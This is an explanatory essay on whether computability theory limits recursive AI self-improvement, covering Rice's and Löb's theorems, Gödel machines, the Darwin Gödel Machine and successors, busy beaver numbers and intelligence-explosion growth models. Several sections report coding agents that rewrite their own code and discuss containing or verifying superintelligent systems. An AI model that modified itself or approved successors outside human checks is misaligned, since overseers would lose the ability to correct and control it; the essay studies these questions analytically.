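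Multiplying two n × n matrices, which is most of the work in running a neural network, has a similar limit. The school method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Many researchers expected the exponent to come down to 2, which would make multiplying two matrices take hardly longer than writing them down. On the same day in November, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For n = 10,000, n<sup>3</sup> is 10<sup>12</sup> and n<sup>9/4</sup> is 10<sup>9</sup>, so in theory there is room for a thousand-fold improvement over the school method, though constant factors may cancel most of it. Aaronson was more surprised by the limit than by the new algorithm, because he had expected any proof that the exponent is above 2 to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

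The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October, limits approximation. It concerns systems of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknown numbers, counted around a clock face with p hours, where p is a large fixed number. As Dana Moshkovitz states the theorem on Aaronson's blog, when some choice of numbers satisfies 99% of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies even 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3SAT.

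The same release also settled the limits for more familiar problems. One of these is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing any higher percentage is now known to be NP-hard.

This weakens Gwern's reply to Naam a little, because approximation does not always get around a hard problem. But the theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and programs often do much better than 87.8% on networks that people care about. Its conclusion that the approximation is slow also depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

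### Can a closed system add information to itself?

Another argument against self-improvement is about information instead of time. By Mahoney's reasoning about algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity, a system without outside input could rewrite itself 10<sup>100</sup> times and add only about 330 bits, as much as a sentence of 40 letters. If intelligence needs information, such a system could hardly become more intelligent.

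Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a theorem in 2006 that seems to supply the missing link. It says that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem:

1. Take any program P that tries to predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far.
2. Build a sequence by running P at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction.
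3. P is wrong about every bit of this sequence, so it never learns to predict it.
4. The program that prints the sequence is only P plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than P.
5. Therefore a predictor always fails on some sequence that is about as complex as the predictor itself.

Together, the two results imply that a closed system can't gain much complexity, and that without more complexity it can't become a better universal predictor. Both results are correct, but the argument is much weaker than it looks. The sequence in Legg's proof is constructed only to make P fail, and P could fail on it while predicting everything people care about extremely well. A language model with 10<sup>11</sup> 16-bit parameters already has room for more than a trillion bits, so Legg's theorem leaves it plenty of room to become a better predictor.

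The larger problem, as with the table of primes, is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A very short program can play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game and picking the best move. This program is much shorter than the file that stores a mediocre neural network. But Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, so the program could not finish its first move in any practical amount of time. A player that has to move within a minute needs knowledge of good and bad positions, and in Kolmogorov's sense this knowledge adds almost no information to the rules.

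DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero acquired that knowledge in a nearly closed system. It started from the rules and random play, and trained only on games against itself. After three days it surpassed the original AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, according to Tennyson Bardwell, a student whose report appears on Aaronson's blog. The final network contains tens of millions of numbers, but a short program could reproduce them all by repeating the training with a simple formula in place of the random choices. The network's Kolmogorov complexity therefore hardly increased as its play went from hopeless to superhuman.

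Marc Finzi and co-authors offer a better measure, called epiplexity, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Kolmogorov complexity assumes an observer with unlimited time, while epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with limited time can learn from data. It is the length of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among models that can run within the time limit. The rest of the description covers whatever still looks random to that observer.

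On this measure, computation can create information. A good formula for pseudo-random numbers turns a short starting value into a billion digits that look random to anyone with limited time and contain almost nothing to learn. The rules of Go are also short, but a strong player's games are full of patterns that help in other games. A system that works out such games from the rules gives itself something new to learn, although an observer with unlimited time would already know it from the rules.

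This answers the general claim that a closed system can't teach itself anything, but many tasks lack the automatic check that self-play in Go has. The rules determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero could check every result itself with very little computation. A proof checker such as Lean can check mathematical proofs in the same way. Without such a check, a system that trains on its own output may reinforce its mistakes.

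## Do undecidability theorems stop a system from improving itself?

Undecidability theorems do not stop a system from improving itself. They show that no single method can correctly judge every possible change to a program, but a self-improving system doesn't need one. It can choose which changes to consider and discard the ones it can't judge. The theorems do limit how certain the system can be that a change is safe.

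### Rice's theorem

The American logician Henry Gordon Rice published the most general of these theorems in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes. "Prints 0 for every input" is such a property, because two programs with the same outputs either both have it or both lack it. "Has fewer than a thousand lines" and "answers within ten seconds" are not, because programs with the same outputs can differ in length and speed. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can determine in every case whether a given program has it.

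Being at least as good as an old program on every input is a property of this kind, so Rice's theorem applies to it. We can also prove this case directly from the halting problem. Suppose the old program, O, correctly determines whether any given number is prime.

1. Suppose that a program J can compare any edited program with O. J answers "yes" if the edited program is right about every number, as O is, and "no" otherwise.
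2. Take any program P and any input for it.
3. Write an edited version of O, called E. Given a number n, E first runs P on its input for n steps. If P has not stopped by then, E gives the same answer as O. If P has stopped, E gives the opposite answer.
4. If P never halts, E always agrees with O, and J answers "yes". If P halts after 1,000 steps, E is right about every number below 1,000 and wrong about all the others, and J answers "no".
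5. J would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

O and E always finish, so the difficulty isn't that an edited program might run for ever. Testing doesn't remove the difficulty, because if P halts after 10<sup>30</sup> steps, E will pass every test that anyone has time to finish.

But nobody would improve a prime tester by inserting an unrelated program into it. J has to judge every edit, including those designed to be impossible to judge. A programmer or an AI system can reject E because the inserted part has no clear purpose, although this policy will sometimes reject a harmless or even a good edit. Rice's theorem would block self-improvement only if every useful edit were as hard to judge as E, and many are easy to judge.

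Most improvements don't have to meet such a strict standard. People usually accept an edit that makes a program a hundred times faster but slightly worse in one rare case.

### Proofs, cautious checkers and simpler languages

It is often possible to prove that a particular edit works. Suppose a system replaces its slow sorting method with merge sort. Merging two ordered lists gives an ordered list, so if merge sort works for short lists, it also works for lists twice as long. It works for a list with one item, so it works for every list. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

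Proofs about large programs exist, but they take much more work. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a self-improving system could attach a proof to each edit and have a small program that never changes check it.

Another option is a checker that may answer "don't know". It could search for up to an hour, accepting an edit if it finds a proof that the new version is no worse, rejecting the edit if it finds an input on which the new version does worse, and otherwise answering "don't know". Such a checker always stops and is never wrong, and Rice's theorem allows this because the checker doesn't settle every case. If a system keeps only the edits that the checker accepts, no version will be worse than the one before. The type checkers built into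 many programming languages are similarly cautious, and reject some programs that would have run well.

A third option is to write programs in a more limited language. If two programs can use only a fixed amount of memory, each has finitely many possible states, and a checker can in principle compare them completely. Forbidding endless loops is not enough, because E runs P for only n steps and can still be written in a language that makes programs fix the length of each loop before starting it.

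### When a learner can do without its teacher

Lu's work on self-improving agents contains a good example of a limited language. A learner must work out a rule by asking a teacher who always answers correctly. In the simplest case, the teacher secretly picks some of the last three positions in a binary number. When the learner asks about a number, the teacher answers 1 if an odd number of the digits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise.

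Suppose the teacher has picked the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. The learner can't be sure of the rule, because the teacher would have given the same answers after picking only the first of the three digits. The question about 6 added no information, because its answer follows from the other two. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, only one rule fits. The learner then knows for certain the answer for every whole number, and no longer needs the teacher after three questions.

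The learner can do this because it knows in advance what form the rule takes. Lu proves that no general method can supply this kind of knowledge, even when there are only two possible rules and the learner has a program for each. The learner needs a finite list of questions that will expose any difference between the two programs. A method that always produced such a list would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program P halts, we could give the method one program that always answers 0 and another that answers 1 for n if P has halted within n steps, and 0 otherwise. P halts if and only if these two programs disagree about some question on the list.

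This argument, like the one about the edited prime tester, relies on pairs of programs that look different but always give the same output. If somebody guarantees that the two rules differ, the learner can try one number after another until it finds a difference. For many particular rules, such as those about binary digits, a person or an AI system can find the necessary proof, which takes only a line or two.

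### Low risk instead of certainty

Most learners don't need to be right about every input. Lu compared several ways of deciding when to dismiss the teacher, using rules with 8, 12 or 16 digits. In the hardest condition, 99% of inputs came from a quarter of the possible inputs, and the other 1% from the whole range. There were 600 trials.

One method aimed for an error rate of at most 2%. The learner stopped learning for a moment and answered 252 new questions. If it got them all right, it dismissed the teacher. Otherwise it learned some more and tried again, up to eight times in all. A learner that is wrong more than 2% of the time has a chance of less than

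0.98<sup>252</sup> ≈ 0.0062

of passing one such test, so the chance of passing any of the eight is below 5%. With this method, learners dismissed the teacher in 90.67% of the trials. Their average error rate was about a third of a percent, and none exceeded 2%.

Another method stopped consulting the teacher only when the answers so far determined the answer to every possible question. This happened in 4.83% of the trials, because the inputs the learner needed hardly ever came up before it reached its limit on learning questions. Learners that were given the form of the rule and chose their own questions reached certainty in every trial, after an average of 12 questions. The statistical method used about 953 answers per trial.

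The experiment is small and artificial, but the calculation also applies to a system that tests its own edits. Over a long series of edits, there are many chances for a bad one to pass. Keeping the total risk below 5% takes 252 questions per test for eight tests and 491 per test for 1,000, so the number of questions per test grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Making sure that the questions resemble the system's later work is harder, especially if people give it new kinds of task because it has improved.

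### Programs that cause harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Given any program P, one can add an instruction to do something harmful after P finishes. The combined program causes harm if and only if P halts, so a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem.

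This proof doesn't depend on intelligence or on anything special about harm. By the same argument, no program can determine for every program whether it will ever print the letter "a". Yet we can easily tell that a program that only adds two numbers and prints the result in digits will never print an "a".

The theorem also leaves open whether somebody could prove that a particular AI system is harmless or harmful. Either proof might be extremely difficult, but because AI systems are huge and nobody has an exact definition of harm, not because of undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would contain a program able to run every other program. An ordinary laptop contains one too, and people can still establish a great deal about what a particular laptop's software will do.

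### A machine that waits for a proof

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving system that makes no change without proof. He called it a Gödel machine. It works like this:

1. The machine divides its time between a program that does its ordinary tasks and a program that searches for proofs.
2. It has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its goal, such as collecting as much reward as possible.
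3. The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code, together with a proof that switching to it now would lead to more expected reward than keeping the old code and searching for longer.
4. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch. The new code may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in the third step prevents the machine from accepting a small gain that would rule out a larger one later. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) credits Schmidhuber with showing that such a program "will find a globally optimum solution". This overstates the result, because the machine is optimal only relative to what its axioms can prove. Some changes might be useful even though the machine can't prove that they are, for the reasons Gödel discovered, and Schmidhuber accepted that the machine would have to ignore them.

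Rice's theorem does not stop a Gödel machine from improving itself, because the machine only has to find proofs for some good changes. A much bigger obstacle in practice is that, to prove a change will bring more reward, the machine needs an exact description of at least the relevant part of the world it works in, and nobody can write one for most real tasks.

### Trusting a successor

A Gödel machine may also run into trouble when a change affects how it will judge later changes. The trouble comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let F be a formal system of the kind that Gödel's theorem covers, and let S be any statement in its language. One would expect F to prove "if F proves S, then S is true", since this only says that F is reliable about S. Löb's theorem is that F can prove this only if it already proves S itself. The proof uses Gödel's second theorem,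 by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to F as a new axiom. The larger system proves that F does not prove S.
3. If F does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to F cannot lead to a contradiction. The larger system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, the larger system must therefore be inconsistent.
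5. So "S is false" contradicts F, which means that F proves S.

Suppose an agent acts only when F proves that the action is good, and it is considering building a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check all the successor's future decisions in advance, because it isn't intelligent enough to predict them. It needs a general proof that the successor will do only what F proves to be good, and that whatever F proves to be good is good. By Löb's theorem, F can't prove the second part, so the agent can't approve the successor, even though it relies on F for all its own decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

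One proposed answer is to give the successor a weaker proof system, which the agent's own system can prove reliable. Each successor must then do the same, so each agent can prove less than the one that built it. If the first agent's system can be weakened only a hundred times, the line ends after a hundred generations.

Simply letting each agent trust its successor can also go wrong. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed an example in 2014 in which an agent must press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. The agent reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

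A more promising answer replaces proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. In the long run, it comes to trust its later estimates and becomes confident that its axioms are consistent without having proved it. The program is far too slow to use, but it shows that a reasoner can have good reason to trust its future self.

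Many changes avoid the problem. A proof that a new sorting method gives the same output as the old one doesn't depend on whether a successor's later proofs are reliable. Human mathematicians can't prove from their usual axioms that those axioms are consistent either, but they still teach them to students, who go on to prove things their teachers never thought of. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for a system that accepts no evidence except a proof in its own formal system.

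### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The self-improving systems that people have built rely on tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present the best-known one in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They dropped the requirement of proof because, in practice, nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests seems useful to an agent that writes software, but a tool designed for one set-up might confuse the agent in another. Whether it helps depends on the language model and the task, so the only way to find out is to try it.

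The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code. The code gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code.
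3. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, and then more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The first agent solved 20.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix real faults in open-source software. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, but the agents had given themselves better editing tools, for instance, and had begun to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

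The archive was important because a system that kept only immediate improvements would have lost the winning line. In rounds 4 and 56, agents in that line scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later beat all earlier agents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a greedy version of the search reached only 39.7%. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the agents had become better at improving themselves as well as at the tasks.

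The improvements also worked with another language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. This is good evidence that the system had found generally useful features. But these results don't guarantee that a new version is at least as good as the old one on every task. The agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

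### Later versions

Several later systems keep the basic design but improve the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the results of all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may produce excellent ones. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system given the true long-run promise of each line of agents could do what a Gödel machine does. Real systems have only estimates from tests. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, the Red Queen Gödel Machine develops a reviewer along with the coding agent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the improvements.

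In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the agent more evidence before each edit. The agent can compare two of its attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with another agent's. They ran their system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the same language model and the same number of tests. For the last two rows of the table, the agents evolved on Polyglot and then attempted a new kind of task.

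| Tasks | First agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The third row shows the risk of relying on tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent had gained 27 percentage points on Polyglot, but it did slightly worse than the first agent on SWE-bench Pro. The samples are also small. The first row covers only 60 tasks, of which one system solved 47 and the other 44. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an edit is "correct, general, or maintainable".

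Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine, but the three results come from different language models, so the differences can't be credited to self-improvement alone. The Mendel Gödel Machine used a newer model, and its first agent scored 68.3% before making any changes to its own code.

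### A limit for everyone

The busy beaver problem, which Wiedermann used in his argument, shows how a system can improve a great deal despite a permanent limit. BB(n) is the most steps that any n-state machine can take before halting. For one to five states, the values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

Anyone who knows BB(n) can determine whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps. If it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because that would solve the halting problem. A program that never gives a wrong value can give BB(n) for only finitely many n. If it gave infinitely many values, one could still solve the halting problem by waiting for BB(m), for some m at least as large as the machine's number of states, and running the machine for BB(m) steps. The limit also applies to a self-improving system and all its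 successors together if they get no uncomputable help from outside, because a single Turing machine can imitate them all.

A system that relies on a fixed set of axioms is subject to the same limit. One can build a Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC can't prove this. ZFC therefore can't settle the busy beaver value for that number of states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly report *TMBR* (2026), a Twitter user claimed in September 2026 to have used GPT-6 Astra to find a 387-state machine whose halting ZFC can't settle, and eight days later claimed to have reduced the number to 256. A computer-checkable version of the proof was still in progress. Stronger axioms can settle more values, but they also fail for large enough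 machines. BusyBeaverWiki also reports a 493-state machine whose halting ZFC can't settle even with an additional axiom about very large infinite sets.

There has been much progress below that limit. The Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* explains that, to find BB(5), an online collaboration had to determine whether each of about 180 million machines halts. The collaboration used many programs, each of which could recognise certain kinds of endless behaviour and left the other machines undecided. About 30 machines remained after these programs had run, and some needed individual proofs. Xu's *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (2024) settles one on which every known method had failed. The complete proof of BB(5)'s value is detailed enough for a computer to check, which takes about ten hours on a laptop.

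The value for six states is still unknown, but it is more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. In this notation, 10↑↑3, for example, is a tower of three tens, or 10 to the power of 10<sup>10</sup>. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is another tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a tower of eight tens. The number of undecided machines is falling quickly, partly because of AI. Treating equivalent machines as one, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 1,064 at the beginning of August 2026, 999 at the end of that month, 797 a month later, and 608 by 30 October.

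AI has also helped settle a value of a related function, the beeping busy beaver. This function counts the steps until a machine uses one of its states for the last time, even if the machine never halts. It is harder to compute than BB, because no program could compute all its values even with a halting oracle. In August 2026 a contributor used Claude to settle the last 290 undecided four-state machines, which proved that the function's fourth value is 32,779,478.

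One of the remaining six-state machines, Antihydra, is much harder than most. In effect, it starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, …

It halts only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If odd and even numbers keep appearing about equally often, as they seem to, this will almost certainly never happen. Nobody has proved that it won't, and nobody can determine BB(6) without settling the question. A better mathematician, human or artificial, might find a proof, but no amount of self-improvement will produce a program that computes BB(n) for every n.

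## Why is the thesis brought into AI forecasts, and what do forecasts depend on?

People bring the Church-Turing thesis into AI forecasts because it looks like a law about what machines can do, and forecasters have few laws to work with. But the thesis doesn't include any rates of progress, and a forecast of self-improvement depends on quantities that people have to measure, such as how much more research each improvement takes than the last and how long the experiments run.

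The thesis is attractive in AI forecasts because a proof about self-improvement would make estimates unnecessary. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* compares recursive self-improvement with a perpetual motion machine, which thermodynamics rules out however clever the inventor is, and looks for a similar proof about self-improvement in mathematics, computability and physics. People who expect an intelligence explosion have a similar motive, because the thesis seems to guarantee from the start that machines can do whatever brains do.

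### Mistakes on both sides

Four mistakes recur in these arguments, among those who expect an explosion as well as among sceptics.

Versions of the thesis are easy to confuse. According to the forum post, the "strong Church-Turing thesis" is that a Turing machine can carry out any real-world computation, and this gives "our first hard limit" on AI. That is close to the physical thesis, which is still open and so can't establish a hard limit. The name adds to the confusion because other writers use it for the extended thesis, which is about speed. A reader who learns that quantum computers may refute the "strong" thesis could wrongly conclude that a quantum AI would solve the halting problem.

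People also forget that Turing machines have unlimited time and memory. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives six reasons to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. One is that the human level is nothing special, so there is no reason to expect an explosion just when machines pass it. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that experts who think the human level is special do so because of the Church-Turing thesis. He states the thesis correctly, for an imaginary person with infinite resources, but in the next sentence he drops that condition and writes that the thesis "creates equivalence between human level intelligence and a Universal Turing Machine". Without the infinite resources, the equivalence means only that people can follow instructions. A patient ten-year-old can do that too, so this ability is no reason to expect an intelligence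 explosion.

Sceptics often take the fact that no method solves every case of a problem to mean that some particular case is beyond every method. One of Walsh's reasons for doubt is that "no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". This is true, but it doesn't identify a single question that a better machine could not answer. Walsh is more careful than most, since he adds that much of AI consists of rules of thumb for problems that are intractable only in the worst case. Yampolskiy's earlier list of obstacles also included problems "unsolvable regardless of level of intelligence applied to them". In 2017 he gave the right answer to both lists when he wrote that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent. The forum post's author also gets this right, pointing out that programmers can write better and better halting detectors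 as long as the detectors may answer "I don't know".

Finally, some people treat a computability class as a ranking of ability. Wiedermann does this in his argument against superintelligence, where he counts a machine as superintelligent only if it belongs to a higher class than the human mind. But the classes group problems, not the people or machines that work on them, so a chess program that beats everyone is in the same class as one that moves at random. Yampolskiy makes the opposite error when he calls a universal machine "very special" in its capabilities, since even the chip in a washing machine is universal apart from its limited memory.

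### What forecasters have to estimate

Good's intelligence explosion is a loop in which better AI leads to better AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links:

1. More capable AI systems do more research work, or better work.
2. More research work adds up to more total research effort, provided that there is enough computing power for the experiments.
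3. More research effort produces more capable AI systems.

Any of the links can be weak. The first fails if a model becomes twice as good at exams but no better at choosing experiments. The second fails if a thousand excellent researchers have to queue for the same computers.

The third link depends on the returns to research and to computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the computing power used to train a language model reduced its average prediction error by about 3%. Language models have still improved enormously, because companies have doubled the computing power many times and because a small fall in error can make a large difference to what a model can do.

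Data matter too, especially now that models learn so much from trying tasks that a program can check, such as proofs and code. Experiments also take time, and a three-month training run delays a fast-thinking researcher as long as a slow one. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) adds energy to power the computers and capital to pay for them.

### A model with one unknown

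A small model shows how much can depend on one of these numbers. Suppose that research speed doubles whenever the ability of AI doubles, and that each doubling of ability needs f times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the nth takes

12 × (f/2)<sup>n−1</sup> months,

because there is f<sup>n−1</sup> times as much work, and researchers do it 2<sup>n−1</sup> times as fast.

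| f | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time until ability is 1,024 times as great |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1, 3.8 | 45 months |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.75 | 113 years |

With f = 1.5, the doublings together take less than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months, however many there are. With f = 2 the pace is steady, and with f = 3 progress slows from the first year.

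Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. Good's explosion can therefore happen despite diminishing returns, if research speeds up faster than the work needed to find each improvement grows.

Jafari and colleagues use a continuous version of the same idea, in which ability I grows at the rate aI<sup>p</sup>. Ability becomes infinite in a finite time only when p is greater than 1. The two models match if p = 2 − log<sub>2</sub> f, so f = 1.5 corresponds to p ≈ 1.4, f = 2 to p = 1, and f = 3 to p ≈ 0.4. For f = 1.5, their formula for when ability becomes infinite also gives 48 months.

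Even if every version of the Church-Turing thesis is true, we can't use it to choose between these cases, for example to decide whether f is 1.5 or 3. A laptop can calculate all three schedules, and the AI systems at every stage of each schedule compute only computable functions.

### Work that nobody can hurry

The model assumes that all research speeds up together. Suppose instead that, at the start, a tenth of the time goes on something that better AI can't hurry, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of computers. Let f be 1.5 for this part as well as for the rest. The nth doubling then takes

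12 × (0.9 × 0.75<sup>n−1</sup> + 0.1 × 1.5<sup>n−1</sup>) months,

and the first seven take about 12, 9.9, 8.8, 8.6, 9.5, 11.7 and 15.6 months. Progress speeds up for three years and then slows down. Someone who saw only the first three doublings might well predict an explosion.

But seven doublings still increase ability 128-fold in a little over six years. Forecasters can therefore disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion and still agree that AI will change enormously within a decade.

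### Infinity and the physical ceilings

Taken literally, f = 1.5 means that research speed doubles infinitely many times within 48 months. That would amount to an accelerating machine, which the physical thesis excludes. This is the only point where the thesis bears on such a forecast. If the physical thesis is true, research speed must stop following this schedule before month 48, but the thesis allows that to happen after ten doublings or after a billion.

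Physics sets tighter limits. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and draws a kilowatt uses 10<sup>−12</sup> joules per operation. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, it must use at least 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules. Such chips could therefore become roughly 300,000 times as efficient before reaching this limit, which is about 18 doublings. According to Koomey's law, which Walsh cites, the number of computations per joule has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. At that pace, 18 doublings would take nearly 30 years. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit.

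A more basic limit comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who worked out in 2000 how fast one kilogram of matter could possibly compute. By quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change state at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. If all the energy in a kilogram, about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, went into computing, the limit would be

4 × (9 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ÷ (6.6 × 10<sup>−34</sup>) ≈ 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second.

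That is about 119 doublings above a one-kilogram device that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Nobody could build such a computer, because its matter would have to become something like a thermonuclear explosion.

These ceilings rule out infinite growth but are very high. Suppose that every doubling of research speed needed chips that were twice as efficient, and that the process stopped at Landauer's limit. With f = 1.5, it would stop about eight days before the end of the 48 months, when ability had already grown 260,000-fold. It is therefore a mistake to assume that growth is harmless because it has a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, his response to the AI researcher François Chollet, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

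The schedule would probably fail much earlier, for more ordinary reasons. Its 41st doubling would take about five minutes, but nobody can train and test a large AI system in that time, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. Jafari and colleagues treat a data centre's power supply and memory bandwidth as limits on improvement, and suggest that operators could deliberately restrict power to keep growth under control.

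### What would explode?

So far "ability" has had no unit. Walsh points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. The exponent p that Jafari and colleagues want to estimate from benchmark data also depends on the scale. A quantity that doubles every year has p = 1, but its logarithm has p = 0 because it rises by the same amount every year.

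In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, imagined a society of simulated minds in a virtual world. If faster hardware speeds up the minds and their world together, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. Speed has exploded, but nobody has become more intelligent. The extra computing power could instead run more minds at the old speed, which would be a population explosion. For intelligence itself to explode, the minds would have to get better at solving problems.

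Even then, intelligence might not grow without limit. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the average reward it would collect across all computable environments, counting simpler environments more. By this measure intelligence has a maximum, which an ideal agent called AIXI reaches. No program can be AIXI, because its calculations are uncomputable, but better and better programs could approach its score. Hutter saw that this limit might not matter much, since a tiny advantage near the top of the scale could decide which agent wins, as in a sprint.

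The score has a maximum because of how Hutter and Legg defined it, not because the Church-Turing thesis limits self-improvement. Similarly, a maximum exam mark of 100% doesn't limit how much a student can learn.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth rates that believers assume, rather than arguing from computability. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement will then quickly make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. As an example of the assumed growth, he takes a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. He thinks claims like this need very strong evidence, because fast growth seldom lasts. For example,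 world population grew so fast in the mid-twentieth century that a 1960 paper projected an infinite population by 2026.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, and the later ones are deep and wary. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Making chips denser at the usual pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve the problem, because the difficulty comes from the ideas left to find rather than from the researchers.

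Diminishing returns seem very likely, but the chip example doesn't show that they are steep enough. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014. The research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over that time, so f was only about 1.15 (1.15<sup>21</sup> is about 19), far below 2. Unlike better crops, better AI systems may well design the next generation.

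However, the limit of 2 for f assumes that research speed doubles each time. If doubling the ability of AI made research only 1.1 times as fast, an f of 1.15 would already mean a slowdown. Whether progress slows therefore depends on how quickly research speeds up compared with how quickly it gets harder, and data about drugs and chips measure only the second.

General mathematics can settle little about whether self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion. Walsh pointed out that if each improvement is half as large as the last, a system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy replied that the terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also shrink, yet their sum exceeds any limit. This is correct, but the sum doesn't pass 10 until the 12,367th term, and growth that slow would not be an explosion.

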